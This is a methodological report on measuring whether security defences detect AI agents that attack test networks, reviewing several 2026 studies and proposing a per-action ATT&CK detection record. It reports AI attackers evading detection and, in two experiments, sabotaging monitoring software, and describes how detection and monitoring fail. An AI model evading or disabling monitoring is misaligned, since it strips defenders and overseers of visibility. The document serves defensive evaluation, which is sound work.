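Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once and had a perfect average in the two areas other than evasion. The two it never solved must therefore have been evasion tasks, and its average on the other evasion tasks must have been above 52 per cent. If every task has equal weight, there were at least five evasion tasks, because two complete failures out of four would have limited the average to 50 per cent.

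Irregular says it withholds technical details of the new software flaws that GPT-6 Astra found because some may still be present in systems that people use. It gives no reason for publishing only the average evasion score.

### Alert totals when an AI agent defends the network

Two academic studies used AI agents for defence as well as attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared how far an attacking agent got with and without a defending agent. The defender could read the monitoring system's alerts, change passwords, add firewall rules and cut computers off from the network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran the attacks. The defender used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by the lead researchers' company, Alias Robotics.

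The first tests used MHBench, an open-source platform for building small test networks. The attacker had an hour to collect flags, which are pieces of text that prove it reached a computer. On a network of six computers, it collected all six flags when there was no defender, four when a defender protected one computer, and none when defenders protected all six. On a network of 30 computers, defending every computer reduced its total from 20 flags to none.

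Those zeros are very weak evidence of detection. On the larger network, the defenders blocked incoming traffic on all the computers before the attacker could get established, which a defender can do without noticing the attacker. This made every server unreachable, so ordinary users would have been locked out too.

The researchers then used two larger ranges from the company CYBER RANGES. One imitates a technology company's network, and the other imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency in a military exercise. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare before each attack.

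| Network | Defender | Length of run | Computers taken over | What the study reports about detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 | Not applicable |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 | 6,192 password guesses detected; first detection after about 2 hours |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 | First detection after about 20 minutes |
| Military | None | About 48 h over several sessions | 16 | Not applicable |
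| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 | 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 | No containment based on alerts about the actual attack |

Thousands of detections can come from very few actions. A long series of password guesses against one login page is a single action, because the guesses all have the same purpose and target. A product that recognised only password guessing could record 6,192 detections and miss everything the attacker did after getting in.

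Something similar may have happened on the company network. The Opus defender detected the guesses and blocked the attacker's address. It had also changed the company users' passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and found the new passwords in the logs. The total of 6,192 does not show whether anything flagged that login, which mattered far more than the guesses.

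Early detection did not help much either. On the company network, alias2-mini noticed the attacker after 20 minutes and Opus after two hours, but alias2-mini still lost as many computers as an undefended network. It later locked itself out of its own machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call its detection ten times faster, though these times differ by a factor of six. They also write that it noticed suspicious connections within 54 seconds. It isn't obvious which event the 20 minutes refers to, so a study that reports a detection time should also define what counts as detection.

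The two runs on the defended military network ended with the same result for different reasons. The Opus defender noticed the attack through the alerts and fully contained it within 48 minutes. The smaller model put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the firewalls under attack and watched the wrong part of the network, but strong passwords and other existing protections kept the attacker out. A reader who saw only "0 computers" would think the two defenders had done equally well.

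The study's closest match to MITRE's format is a table of 14 entries from two of the runs. Each entry gives the ATT&CK tactic and technique, the tool, the target and whether the attacker's action succeeded. The table doesn't show whether the defences registered the action, and one more column for that would have made it a simple detection record. The researchers also place both agents' actions on shared timelines and list 17 actions by the Opus defender on the military network, so readers can follow parts of the defence in order.

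Outsiders could repeat the work on MHBench, which is open source, but not the CYBER RANGES runs, because those scenarios are not public. The researchers also left out the names of the CYBER RANGES computers because of a non-disclosure requirement.

### The first detection in 20 experiments

Many of the same researchers used the two larger ranges again in June, this time with a standard measure of detection. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could imitate a particular hacking group well enough to mislead investigators. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the profiles of five groups and ran each profile on both ranges against both defending models, for 20 experiments in total.

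The attacker took over between 2 and 12 computers in each of the ten experiments on the company network, averaging 4.6 against the Opus defender and 9.8 against alias2-mini. All ten experiments on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. In one of these, the attacker took over two computers, but only after the defender's session had ended.

For each experiment, the researchers recorded the time from the attacker's first action to the defender's first alert or response, and what triggered it. These are the results for the company network with Opus as the defender.

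| Imitated group | First detection | Trigger | Computers taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | About 30 minutes | Scanning and password guessing | 6 |
| APT29 | About 2 hours | Password guessing | 3 |
| APT41 | About 21 minutes | Alerts from the monitoring system | 4 |
| APT44 | About 49 minutes | Automated script | 2 |
| Lazarus Group | Never | None | 8 |

Of the 20 experiments, 13 have a detection time, with a median of about 30 minutes. The table lists four in which the defender never detected the attacker, although the text gives the number as three. The remaining three experiments have no usable measurement, for instance because the range's console crashed. Even a table this small lets readers find a mistake they could not have found in a summary.

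As in the earlier study, the time of the first detection predicted the outcome poorly. The fastest detection, at 8 minutes, came in an experiment where the attacker still took over all 12 computers. Balassone and colleagues conclude that changing preset passwords before the attack mattered more than noticing the attacker during it. On the military network, barriers between its parts kept the attacker out regardless of when the defender noticed.

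A first detection is only one moment in a long attack. The researchers list the ATT&CK techniques they observed in each experiment, using labels that a language model drafted and a person checked. The counts add up to 384 across the 20 experiments, compared with 13 detection times. Readers can't tell whether the defences registered the other techniques, or whether the defender lost track of the attacker after the first alert.

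Six of the 13 triggers name a behaviour, such as password guessing. The other seven name only the source of the warning, such as "Wazuh alerts" (Wazuh is the range's monitoring system), so readers can't tell which behaviour set it off.

"Never detected" here also means only that the defending agent did not react. The monitoring system may have raised alerts that the agent ignored, stored telemetry that the agent never searched, or collected nothing.

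In eight of the ten experiments on the company network, the attacker also took over a tool that the defenders used to manage their computers. This makes the tool's records weaker evidence, since the attacker might have altered them. The attacking agents otherwise made little effort to hide, according to Balassone and colleagues, so the detection times may be shorter than against an attacker who tried to stay unnoticed.

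The researchers collected both agents' raw logs but do not announce a public release in the main text, and the paper's closing declarations cover only ethics, funding and competing interests. As in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, they withheld the computers' names because of non-disclosure requirements.

### Matching attack steps with a commercial product's records

The defenders in those two studies used open-source monitoring tools. Large companies more often buy a commercial EDR product, which may also act on its own. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested one such product, Microsoft Defender XDR, on a range of eight computers to compare AI agents that adjust its settings between attacks. Defender XDR combines data from computers with data from other sources. The researchers used NodeZero as the intruder, an automated attack tool made by Horizon3.ai, the security company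 where they both work.

To do this, they had to know which settings failed at which step. After each attack, their software attaches an ATT&CK label to each step NodeZero took and looks for matching records from the same computer at about the same time. It also marks successful steps that one of the product's settings should have stopped. This is very close to what a detection record for an AI agent needs, and it shows that researchers can produce one automatically with a product that companies use.

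Prinos and Brush found that the product's data suits analysts who investigate incidents better than researchers who need consistent measurements. Some events appeared in a computer's own log but did not reliably reach the product's searchable database, so Prinos and Brush had to collect data from both. Anyone who relied on the database alone could record a miss when the computer had logged the action.

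Earlier runs also affected later ones. Alerts accumulated across attacks until the product treated the computers as high-risk. It then isolated machines and blocked accounts so early that several runs in a row produced almost no data. The researchers had to clear the old alerts after every experiment. The product's automatic behaviour also changed during the test period, so the same attack could produce a different record on another day. MITRE avoids some of these problems in its detection tests by letting the attack run to the end.

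Prinos and Brush also cite a four-year study of real security teams, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only about 0.01 per cent of these, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks. The AI defenders on the ranges had a much easier job if most of the alerts they saw came from the attacker.

*The Offensive Frontier*, by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, also describes using defensive data to assess AI attackers. Its index scores models on what they do in a live environment, as seen in network traffic, computer logs and an intrusion detection system, rather than on the models' own accounts, which makes the score more trustworthy. But researchers can use logs to confirm that an attack worked without publishing whether the defences recognised it.

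AI companies could report alerts in their system cards, the documents they publish about the abilities and risks of new models. Thesis9's account of OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, dated 17 November, covers the "Critical" rating and the approved security users who can get a more permissive version. OpenAI monitors how that version is used, but this is separate from what an attacked network's defences register.

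### Six items compared

The table compares the studies on six items that an outsider would need in order to check a detection result. "Unclear" means the accounts discussed above do not settle the matter. "Collected" means the researchers gathered the item for their analysis but have not necessarily published it.

| Study | Action log | Technique labels | Detection result per action | Evidence | Defence configuration | Public raw data |
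|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Zero Energy | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Unclear |
| AISI, cloud exercise | No | No | No, two examples | No | Partly, systems unnamed | No |
| Irregular, evasion tasks | No | No | No, one average | No | No | No |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Partly, timelines | Yes, for two runs | Partly, timelines | Unclear | Partly, products and versions | Unclear |
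| Balassone and colleagues | Partly, summaries | Yes | No, first detection only | Trigger only | Partly, products and versions | None announced in main text |
| Prinos and Brush | Collected | Collected | Collected | Collected | Partly | Unclear |

The most important omission is a detection result for each action. Both academic studies with AI defenders labelled the attackers' techniques, which takes considerable work, but did not give a detection result for each one. The studies also publish little evidence. A reader who doubts that a defender noticed an attack after 21 minutes has no screenshot or log extract to check, whereas a MITRE result would include one. Most of the studies describe the defences only in part, usually by naming products or types of protection, but a reader cannot tell from a product's name which of its settings were on.

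The researchers give few reasons for these gaps. Irregular's concern about unfixed flaws applies to the software that GPT-6 Astra broke into, and the non-disclosure requirements in the academic studies apply to the names of computers, so neither explains why detection results are missing. The researchers could have called the computers "server 1" and "server 2" and still reported which actions raised an alert.

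## Making a detection record for each action an AI agent takes

MITRE's staff can enter "None" when a product shows nothing, because they scripted the sub-step and carried it out themselves. Researchers who test an AI agent have no script, so they have to work out from logs what it did, divide this into actions, and then look for what the defences registered.

Failed attempts and repetitions cause much of the extra work. People who write a script choose steps that should work on the network they have built, and decide how often to repeat each one. An agent guesses wrong passwords, tries the same thing with a different tool, and returns an hour later to a server it had given up on. In one experiment by Balassone and colleagues, the agent made more than 80,000 password guesses on the military network. A record with 80,000 entries would be unusable. But if researchers left out the guesses because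 they failed, the record would omit the activity the defences were most likely to notice.

The seven steps below produce a record with these fields.

| Field | Recorded | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Once per run | Model, software that runs its commands, instructions |
| Catalogue | Once per run | ATT&CK version |
| Defence | Once per run | Products, versions, settings, people or agents on duty |
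| Starting state | Once per run | Open alerts, traces of earlier attacks, clock differences |
| Time | Per action | Start and end |
| Commands | Per action | Number, and position in the agent's log |
| Place | Per action | Computer and account used, and the target |
| Purpose | Per action | One sentence |
| Technique | Per action | Tactic, technique and, if the evidence allows, sub-technique |
| Outcome | Per action | Succeeded, failed, blocked or unclear |
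| Registered activity | Per action | Telemetry and alerts, with data source and times |
| Match | Per action | Reason for linking that activity to the action |
| Detection category | Per action | None to Technique, with any delay in minutes |
| Evidence | Per action | Screenshot or log extract |
| Response | Per action | What a person or product did about it, and when |

The technique, detection category, data source and evidence come from MITRE's format.

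### Step 1: two logs and one clock

Researchers need one log of the agent's commands and another of what happened on the range's computers. The software that runs the commands should produce the first log, since it can store each command with its time and output. The agent's own notes are a poor substitute because they contain only what the model wrote down. Balassone and colleagues, for example, told their agents to save their progress in files for teammates. Such files are still useful for explaining what an agent was trying to do.

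*Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* (2025) checked technique labels that a model had derived from network telemetry alone against labels derived from the human attackers' own journals. The journals served as the upper bound on accuracy because telemetry does not record what the attackers wanted.

An AI agent's command log is more complete than a journal, but it can still leave out most of an attack. If the agent starts a script, the log gains only one line, no matter what the script does. In *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026) ran 347 scripted attack tests on a Linux system. They started each test with one command, which led to 24 program executions on average.

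The second log can come from the product under test or from a separate recorder. Using the product saves work, but the log would then omit any action the product missed, so researchers couldn't use it to find those misses. A separate recorder avoids this problem but needs more storage. Lupinacci and colleagues used one that runs in the operating system's kernel, and it wrote 29.8 gigabytes for the 347 tests. Researchers should copy both logs off the range while the agent is working, because agents in at least two of Balassone and colleagues' experiments sabotaged the monitoring software.

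The simplest way to align the logs is to set every machine's clock from the same time server. Virtual machines can still start with the wrong time after being restored from a saved copy. Researchers can check for this by running a harmless command at the start and end of the run and comparing its time in both logs. If a clock is still wrong, the logs show an effect before its cause, such as a program starting 40 seconds before the agent sends the command for it.

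### Step 2: grouping commands into actions

A new action begins when the purpose or the target changes, or when the agent stops for longer than a fixed time, such as ten minutes. If the agent guesses passwords for a login page and returns to it an hour later, that counts as two actions, because the defences have a new chance to detect it.

Researchers could avoid these judgements by treating each command as its own action, but an agent that repeats itself would then fill the record with near-identical entries. They could also group commands into whole stages, such as "searched the network", but this shorter record would hide missed detections within each stage.

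Some cases need a rule of their own:

- If the agent corrects a typing error and tries again, the action continues. If it switches to a different method, a new action begins, since the new method may leave different traces.
- If one command addresses many computers, the group of computers is the target. The record should still show which of them registered the command.
- If one command starts a script that does several things, the researchers have to split it using the second log. Lupinacci and colleagues do this by following each program to the programs it started.
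- If several agents work at once, the researchers group each agent's commands separately. The main attacking agent in Balassone and colleagues' study could start others to work in parallel, so commands with different purposes could alternate in time.

The person who groups the agent's commands into actions should not see the alerts, because knowing where they fell could lead that person to favour the product or the agent without meaning to. Suppose the agent runs ten commands and the EDR product raises an alert about one. Grouping them as a single action would count all ten as detected, while treating each as a separate action would leave nine without an alert. A second person can group part of the log independently. If the two often place the boundaries differently, the grouping rule is too vague.

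Grouping also has to come before labelling because raw logs are too long. Lupinacci and colleagues gave one model the raw logs of their tests, which averaged more than 62,000 lines each. The logs did not fit into the model's input in over half of the tests, and the model found the right technique in 16.4 per cent of all tests. The same model found it in 66.57 per cent when given a condensed graph of which program had started which.

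### Step 3: technique labels and the ATT&CK version

Labellers then assign each action a tactic and a technique from ATT&CK. They should add a sub-technique only if the evidence supports it, because a wrong sub-technique is more misleading than a correct but broader label. Some techniques look alike in the logs. Lupinacci and colleagues give the example of bringing a tool into a network and sending data out of it, since attackers often use similar network programs for both. If two labels remain plausible, the record can give a first choice and an alternative.

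The record also needs the ATT&CK version, because MITRE changes the catalogue's numbers as well as its text. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth, for avoiding notice, and Defense Impairment, for breaking defences. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that Stealth took over the old tactic's number, TA0005. A record that gives only "TA0005" could therefore mean either Defense Evasion or Stealth.

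The same release merged three older entries into one technique, T1685, which MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* defines as tampering with security software to reduce what defenders can see. Balassone and colleagues' paper appeared about six weeks later and mixes old and new numbers. Its appendix lists this behaviour as T1562.001 for two of the imitated groups and as T1685 for a third, so a program that counted techniques by number would treat the two entries as different techniques.

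Researchers can use the newest version of ATT&CK to cover recent methods, such as the techniques involving AI that MITRE added in October 2026, or keep one version for a whole study so that runs from different months are comparable. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK* (Bergeron, 2025) describes MITRE's tools for carrying labels from one version to the next, but someone still has to decide whether an old Defense Evasion entry was an attempt to hide or to break something. MITRE's *Version History* explains that the number after the point marks small corrections, so the record should give the full version number, such as 20.1.

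A program can catch some labelling errors by checking each name and number against MITRE's catalogue. Lupinacci and colleagues found that every model they tested sometimes gave the right name with the wrong number, or the reverse. This check can't catch a valid label on the wrong action.

### Labels from people and from language models

People can consider the context of an action, but they are slow and expensive. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) used language models as additional annotators because relabelling the whole dataset with several experts would have taken too much time and money. Experts also disagree. *SoK* (2025), a survey of language models and honeypots (decoy computers that attract intruders), quotes a description of ATT&CK labelling as "resource-intensive and subjective". The survey also shows that results depend heavily on how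 detailed the labels are. One specialised model assigned the right tactic to over 90 per cent of commands, while GPT-4 reached 72.46 per cent for techniques, which are more specific, in a different study.

Newer models do better. In Lupinacci and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the right technique among its five best guesses 90.91 per cent of the time, and the right sub-technique 74.76 per cent of the time. gpt-oss-120b, the best model the researchers ran on their own computers, reached 66.57 and 46.26 per cent. Running the model locally keeps any passwords in the logs from an outside company, though this matters less for a range with invented data.

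These figures somewhat overstate how well the models would label a detection record, because a record usually has one label per action and the models had five guesses. Mean reciprocal rank counts a correct label as 1 in first place, 1/2 in second place and so on. gpt-oss-120b scored about 0.51 on this measure, so its first guess was right in at most about 51 per cent of tests. The researchers also did not measure how well the models label every action, because each test had only one official label but could involve up to thirty actions.

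*A SoK for SoCs* (2026) found a different weakness in three models given reports on the behaviour of malicious programs. All three missed masquerading, in which a program poses as something harmless, in all 21 reports where it was present. For ten techniques, every model both missed real cases and reported false ones. The errors came from misjudging whether the evidence supported a technique, rather than from a lack of knowledge about the techniques. A model's well-written explanation is therefore weak evidence that its label is right.

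After each experiment, Balassone and colleagues gave the raw logs to the same language model that had carried out the attack and asked it for a timeline, the final state of each computer, and the ATT&CK techniques used. A human supervisor then checked the report against the logs and corrected it. This method is quick, but the supervisor began with the model's answer and may have accepted plausible labels too easily. If the model had mistaken a failed login for a success during the attack, it might also have repeated the mistake when it analysed the log.

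The paper's main result, that 55 to 80 per cent of the observed techniques appear in the imitated group's official profile, depends on the labels. For Lazarus Group, the figure is 21 of 38. If four of those 21 labels were wrong and the correct ones were outside the profile, the share would fall from 55 to 45 per cent. The paper gives no agreement statistic, so readers can't tell how likely such an error is.

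To test the labels, two people could independently label a random sample of 100 actions from the 20 experiments, without seeing the model's draft or the name of the imitated group. The researchers would then calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the two people agree on 80 of 100 actions, and each labels 60 per cent of the actions as discovery, 30 per cent as password theft and 10 per cent as lateral movement. They would agree on 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46 per cent by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.46) / 0.54, or 0.63. The researchers would then compare the published labels with each person's. A kappa near 0.6 in that comparison would mean that the published labels agree with a person about as well as another person does. A kappa of 0.3 would be a reason to have people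 label every action.

The sample should include enough failed attempts and rare techniques, because a model could otherwise score well just by getting common network scans right. The 80 per cent agreement would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and a sample of only 20 or 30 actions would make that margin too large.

Two recent studies organised such a check in different ways. In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026), GPT-5.1 proposed techniques, and two people looked for wrong labels and techniques it had missed. They settled their disagreements by discussion. Most of these were about the choice of sub-technique or code with more than one use. For *Beyond Single Reports* (2026), two researchers independently matched techniques to security measures, and a third decided the 26 cases in which they differed. A third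 person prevents the more forceful researcher from winning every discussion. With either method, researchers should calculate kappa before settling disagreements.

### Step 4: success, failure and blocking

An action can fail on its own or because a defence blocked it. In Lupinacci and colleagues' study, 181 of the 347 tests failed, mainly because a program was missing or the user lacked the necessary rights. Counting every failed action as blocked would wrongly credit the defences with stopping 181 tests.

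To record an action as blocked, researchers need evidence of the block itself. Prinos and Brush had records from both their attack tool, NodeZero, and the defensive product, Microsoft Defender XDR. In 15 of 2,388 actions, NodeZero recorded that its program had reached the target but something had prevented it from running. For 13 of these, Defender had recorded a block on the same computer within five minutes. The other two blocks appeared only in NodeZero's records, so a researcher with only Defender's data would have missed them.

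Researchers also need to check the target to confirm that an action succeeded, because a command can return no error and still achieve nothing. To confirm that the agent stole a password, they can look in the second log for a session under the new account. They can also find mistakes in the record later in the run, for instance when the agent uses a password that it was recorded as failing to obtain.

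A separate outcome field prevents confusion about what "observed" means. In one of Balassone and colleagues' experiments, the agent sent phishing emails but got no response. The paper includes Phishing among that experiment's observed techniques, yet lists initial access through targeted phishing as absent from all five profiles. Both statements make sense once the reader knows that the attempt failed.

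Failed actions are harder to label precisely, since they leave fewer traces. With access to ATT&CK's descriptions, gpt-oss-120b included the right sub-technique in its five guesses for 60.36 per cent of successful tests but only 31.07 per cent of failed ones. It did slightly better at identifying the broader technique on failed tests than on successful ones. Researchers will therefore often have to record a failed action's technique without a sub-technique.

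### Step 5: matching alerts to actions

The best way to match an alert to an action is by process, meaning a running copy of a program. If an alert names a process and the second log shows that the agent's command started it, the alert almost certainly belongs to that action. Operating systems reuse process numbers during long sessions, so Lupinacci and colleagues used identifiers that stay unique throughout the recording.

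Many alerts name only a computer or an account. Researchers then have to choose a time window around the action, which is difficult. Prinos and Brush examined two Defender settings, one against stealing passwords from Windows' memory and one against running commands remotely. Neither setting logged a block within 60 seconds of a matching attack action, and the median delays were between 8 and 24 minutes. Microsoft also reports such events only once an hour for each process, with the time of the first occurrence, so a second detection in the same hour may leave no entry.

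A wider time window would find late alerts but also produce false matches. The password setting logged 55 events during the experiments, in which NodeZero carried out 370 password-theft actions. At least 38 of the 55 came from an ordinary Windows process, svchost.exe. A researcher who matched by computer and time alone could have credited the product with detecting the attacker when the product had reacted to harmless activity.

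Researchers can estimate this error by letting the range run for a day without an agent. They then place the agent's actions on that day's timeline and match them to that day's alerts. If 6 of 30 actions match an alert, the window is too wide or the matching must use more than time and place.

Some alerts don't result from any of the attacking agent's actions. For example, both of Balassone and colleagues' ranges contained malicious files from simulated earlier break-ins, and the defending agent was also changing passwords and firewall rules. Researchers should list these alerts separately, since assigning them to the attacker's actions would overstate how much of the attack the defences detected. When an alert fits two actions equally well, researchers should include it in both records and mark the match as uncertain.

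### Step 6: detection category and evidence

Researchers can assign each action one of MITRE's detection categories, which range from None to Technique. MITRE's staff fix the criteria before the test. When an AI agent runs the test, someone who has already seen a product's weak alert may be tempted to write criteria that the alert meets. To avoid this, researchers can write criteria for common techniques before the run and have someone who doesn't know the product's name judge the remaining cases. If two similar actions have the same evidence but different categories, the criteria were too loose or someone applied them inconsistently.

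The record of a late alert needs to give the delay in minutes, which MITRE's "Delayed" label leaves out. If the action was detected, the record can include both a screenshot, which shows what an analyst would have seen, and a log extract, which others can search for details.

An entry of "none" also needs evidence. The second log has to show that the action took place, and the record should state where the researchers searched and for what period. They also need to know that the product was working. Prinos and Brush ran seven automatic checks before each experiment, including that the computers were reachable and that Defender was connected and healthy. Triggering a harmless test event on each computer before and after the run would serve a similar purpose. If the event does not arrive, the entry should be "unclear".

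### Step 7: the defence's settings and any response

The record should include a product's settings as well as its name and version. Prinos and Brush complain that MITRE's public results do not disclose the settings vendors change to improve their scores. Even unchanged settings do not guarantee the same behaviour. Defender's automatic component blocked a user's activity 111 times in a test on 18 May and 991 times in a test on 20 May, although no additional protections were switched on. Researchers should therefore record the date, which automatic functions were on, and whether they cleared old alerts before the run.

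Testers could switch off the product's automatic functions to make runs easier to compare. But customers normally leave them on, so the results would apply to fewer real networks. Prinos and Brush recommend reporting the effects of chosen settings and automatic functions side by side. Running the same attack at the start and end of a study would show whether the product had changed in between.

The arrangement of the defenders matters as well, because "defended by Claude Opus 4.6" could describe any of the three that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried on small networks: one agent at a critical point, one agent on each computer, or a single agent with full control of all the computers.

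The record should state what human or AI defenders knew in advance, when they saw an alert and what they did. Balassone and colleagues told their defending agent that an attacker would soon arrive, and not to cut off remote access to the machine the attacker worked from, since the attacking agent needed that connection. A defender with this warning may notice more than a security team would during routine work, and the restriction may limit its response.

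### A run of 400 commands

Suppose an agent has to steal the payroll file from the thirty-computer test range, starting from an employee's account on workstation 7. It runs 400 commands between 09:00 and 12:30. Ninety of them only edit notes and scripts on the agent's own machine. The researchers group the other 310 into 30 actions, using ATT&CK version 20.1 and a ten-minute limit on pauses.

One EDR product runs on every computer in alert-only mode, with no open alerts at the start. An analyst reads the alerts and writes down how they would respond to each one, but does not interfere, so the agent can continue. Two people label the actions. The clocks agree to within a second, and test events from every computer reach the product at 08:50 and 12:40.

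These are the records for three of the earlier actions.

| Field | Action 4 | Action 12 | Action 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:31–09:38 | 10:14–10:16 | 10:16–10:18 |
| Commands | 84 (lines 41–124) | 6 (lines 203–208) | 11 (lines 209–219) |
| Place | Employee's account, workstation 7 to payroll server | Employee's account, workstation 7 to file server | Employee's account, workstation 7 to file server |
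| Purpose | Guess an administrator's password | Find shared folders | Find passwords in shared files |
| Technique | Credential Access: Brute Force, Password Guessing | Discovery: Network Share Discovery | Credential Access: Unsecured Credentials, Credentials In Files; third person decided |
| Outcome | Failed, wrong passwords | Succeeded | Succeeded, found a password |
| Registered activity | Login records; alert for password guessing at 09:33 | Process telemetry; alert for unusual account activity at 10:19 | File telemetry; same alert at 10:19 |
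| Match | Both computers, account and time | Telemetry by process; alert uncertain, also fits action 13 | Telemetry by process; alert uncertain, also fits action 12 |
| Detection category | Technique | Telemetry, possibly General | Telemetry, possibly General |
| Evidence | Screenshot; server log of 84 refused logins | Screenshot; process log | Screenshot; file log |
| Response | Read at 09:40; would have phoned the employee | Read at 10:25; dismissed as normal work | Same as action 12 |

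Action 4 would have needed 84 records if each command had its own. The action failed, but it gave the analyst a reason to contact the employee almost two hours before the agent reached the payroll file.

The alert at 10:19 lists the employee's account and the file server but no process. The search for folders, the search for passwords or both may have triggered it. The researchers could ask the vendor which events triggered the alert, or repeat the two actions separately on a clean copy of the range. Until they do, entering "General" for both actions would record both as definitely detected, when the alert may have been for only one.

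The other three records come from later in the run, after the agent had obtained an administrator's password.

| Field | Action 18 | Action 24 | Action 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:47–10:48 | 11:20–11:21 | 11:31–11:32 |
| Commands | 3 (lines 290–292) | 2 (lines 341–342) | 1 (line 358) |
| Place | Administrator's account on workstation 11 | Administrator's account on payroll server | Administrator's account on payroll server |
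| Purpose | Obtain more passwords from memory | Read the payroll file | Pack the file for removal |
| Technique | Credential Access: OS Credential Dumping, LSASS Memory | Collection: Data from Local System | Collection: Archive Collected Data, Archive via Utility |
| Outcome | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Registered activity | Process telemetry at 10:47; alert for password theft at 11:09 | File telemetry at 11:20; no alert | Nothing found |
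| Match | Unique process identifier | Process and file name | Search by process and file name, 11:30–12:30 |
| Detection category | Technique, 22 minutes late | Telemetry | None |
| Evidence | Screenshot; process log | Log extract | Separate recorder's entry for the new archive; search results |
| Response | Read at 11:12; would have isolated workstation 11 | None, no alert to read | None, no alert to read |

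A five-minute window would have missed the alert for action 18, but the process identifier links the alert to the action despite the delay. The agent moved to the payroll server at 10:58, before the analyst read the alert, so isolating workstation 11 might have come too late to stop the theft.

Actions 24 and 27 gave the analyst nothing to react to, and only action 24 left a trace in the EDR product. The researchers know about the archive only from the agent's command log and the separate recorder. If the EDR product had been their only source for the range's log, they could easily have mistaken action 27 for a command that never ran.

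## Adding up the records and comparing models or defences

Twelve 60-action runs produce 720 detection records, far more than most readers will go through. Researchers have to summarise them, so the choice of summary can decide which agent looks stealthier or which product looks better.

### Measures for a run

The run against the payroll server began at 09:00 and had 30 actions. Suppose six of them had a clear alert, and a seventh alert fitted two neighbouring actions equally well.

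| Measure | Calculation | Payroll run |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions alerted on | Actions with an alert / all actions | 7 or 8 of 30, so 23 to 27% |
| Time to first alert | Time of first alert − start of run | 33 minutes |
| Actions before first alert | Actions completed when the alert appeared | 3 |
| Lead time | Time the agent reached the goal − time of first alert | 107 minutes |
| Share of runs with an alert | Runs with at least one alert / all runs | 1 of 1 |

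The count of actions before the first alert should end when the alert appeared, not at the action that caused it. An alert can arrive late, as the one about password theft did in the payroll run.

MITRE's closest equivalent to the share of actions is analytic coverage, which Shen and colleagues describe as the number of sub-steps for which a product gave some context beyond telemetry. Until 2022, MITRE also published a detection count, which could exceed the number of sub-steps. In the Carbanak and FIN7 round, MITRE recorded 7,350 detections for 5,046 pairs of vendor and sub-step.

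Runs without an alert have no time to first alert, and leaving them out can make the defence look faster than it was. For example, Balassone and colleagues' median of about 30 minutes covers only the 13 experiments with a detection time. If the four attacks that the defender never noticed count as slower than the rest, the median becomes the ninth fastest time of 17 instead of the seventh fastest of 13, so it either stays the same or rises.

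A positive lead time means that the alert came before the agent reached its goal, but the defenders may still have failed to stop it. On the company network used by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the Claude Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini defenders both lost the network despite detecting the attacker before its decisive move, which was to copy the password data of every account from the central Windows server. Claude Opus 4.6 first detected the attacker about two and a half hours before that move, and alias2-mini about 84 minutes before it.

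Human teams differ just as much. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attacked two organisations at the same time, with their consent and using the same methods. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), staff at a water utility caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network within 10, 2 and 20 minutes. Nobody at the other organisation, a government services body, responded. CISA's testers still gained full control of the Windows network at both. Researchers can calculate lead time from detection records, but they need real defenders to find out what a team would do with it.

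### From a chance per action to a chance per run

Suppose each action has a 5 per cent chance of an alert, independently of the others. The chance of at least one alert in a run of n actions is then

P(at least one alert) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05 and n = 60, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. Half of runs would have an alert by the 14th action. An agent that looks stealthy when each action is judged separately would therefore finish only about one 60-action run in 20 without an alert.

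But the actions in a run are not independent. An agent that finds a scanning tool useful will keep using it, and the tool leaves similar traces each time. The product's state also changes. It may add new events to an existing case instead of raising another alert, or treat a computer as high-risk after several alerts and react more readily, as Prinos and Brush saw with Microsoft Defender.

Two sets of runs can have the same share of actions that trigger an alert but very different shares of runs with an alert. Suppose every run has 60 actions. If one run in 20 uses a tool that triggers an alert on every action, and the other 19 trigger none, the products alert on 5 per cent of actions and 5 per cent of runs. If every run instead includes exactly three actions that the products always recognise, and nothing else triggers an alert, the share of actions is still 5 per cent, but every run has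 an alert. Researchers therefore have to count the runs with an alert directly.

### The run as the unit of sampling

Dependence between actions also affects how precise a result is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, discusses the same problem in tests that ask a language model several questions about one text. If the answers about a text are perfectly correlated, together they count as one observation. In one reading test, the standard error, a measure of how far a result may be off by chance, was three times as large once Miller accounted for which questions shared a text.

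For an intrusion study, the group is the run. If all runs have the same number of actions, researchers can calculate the share of actions alerted on in each run and use the spread between runs:

standard error = standard deviation of the runs' shares / √(number of runs)

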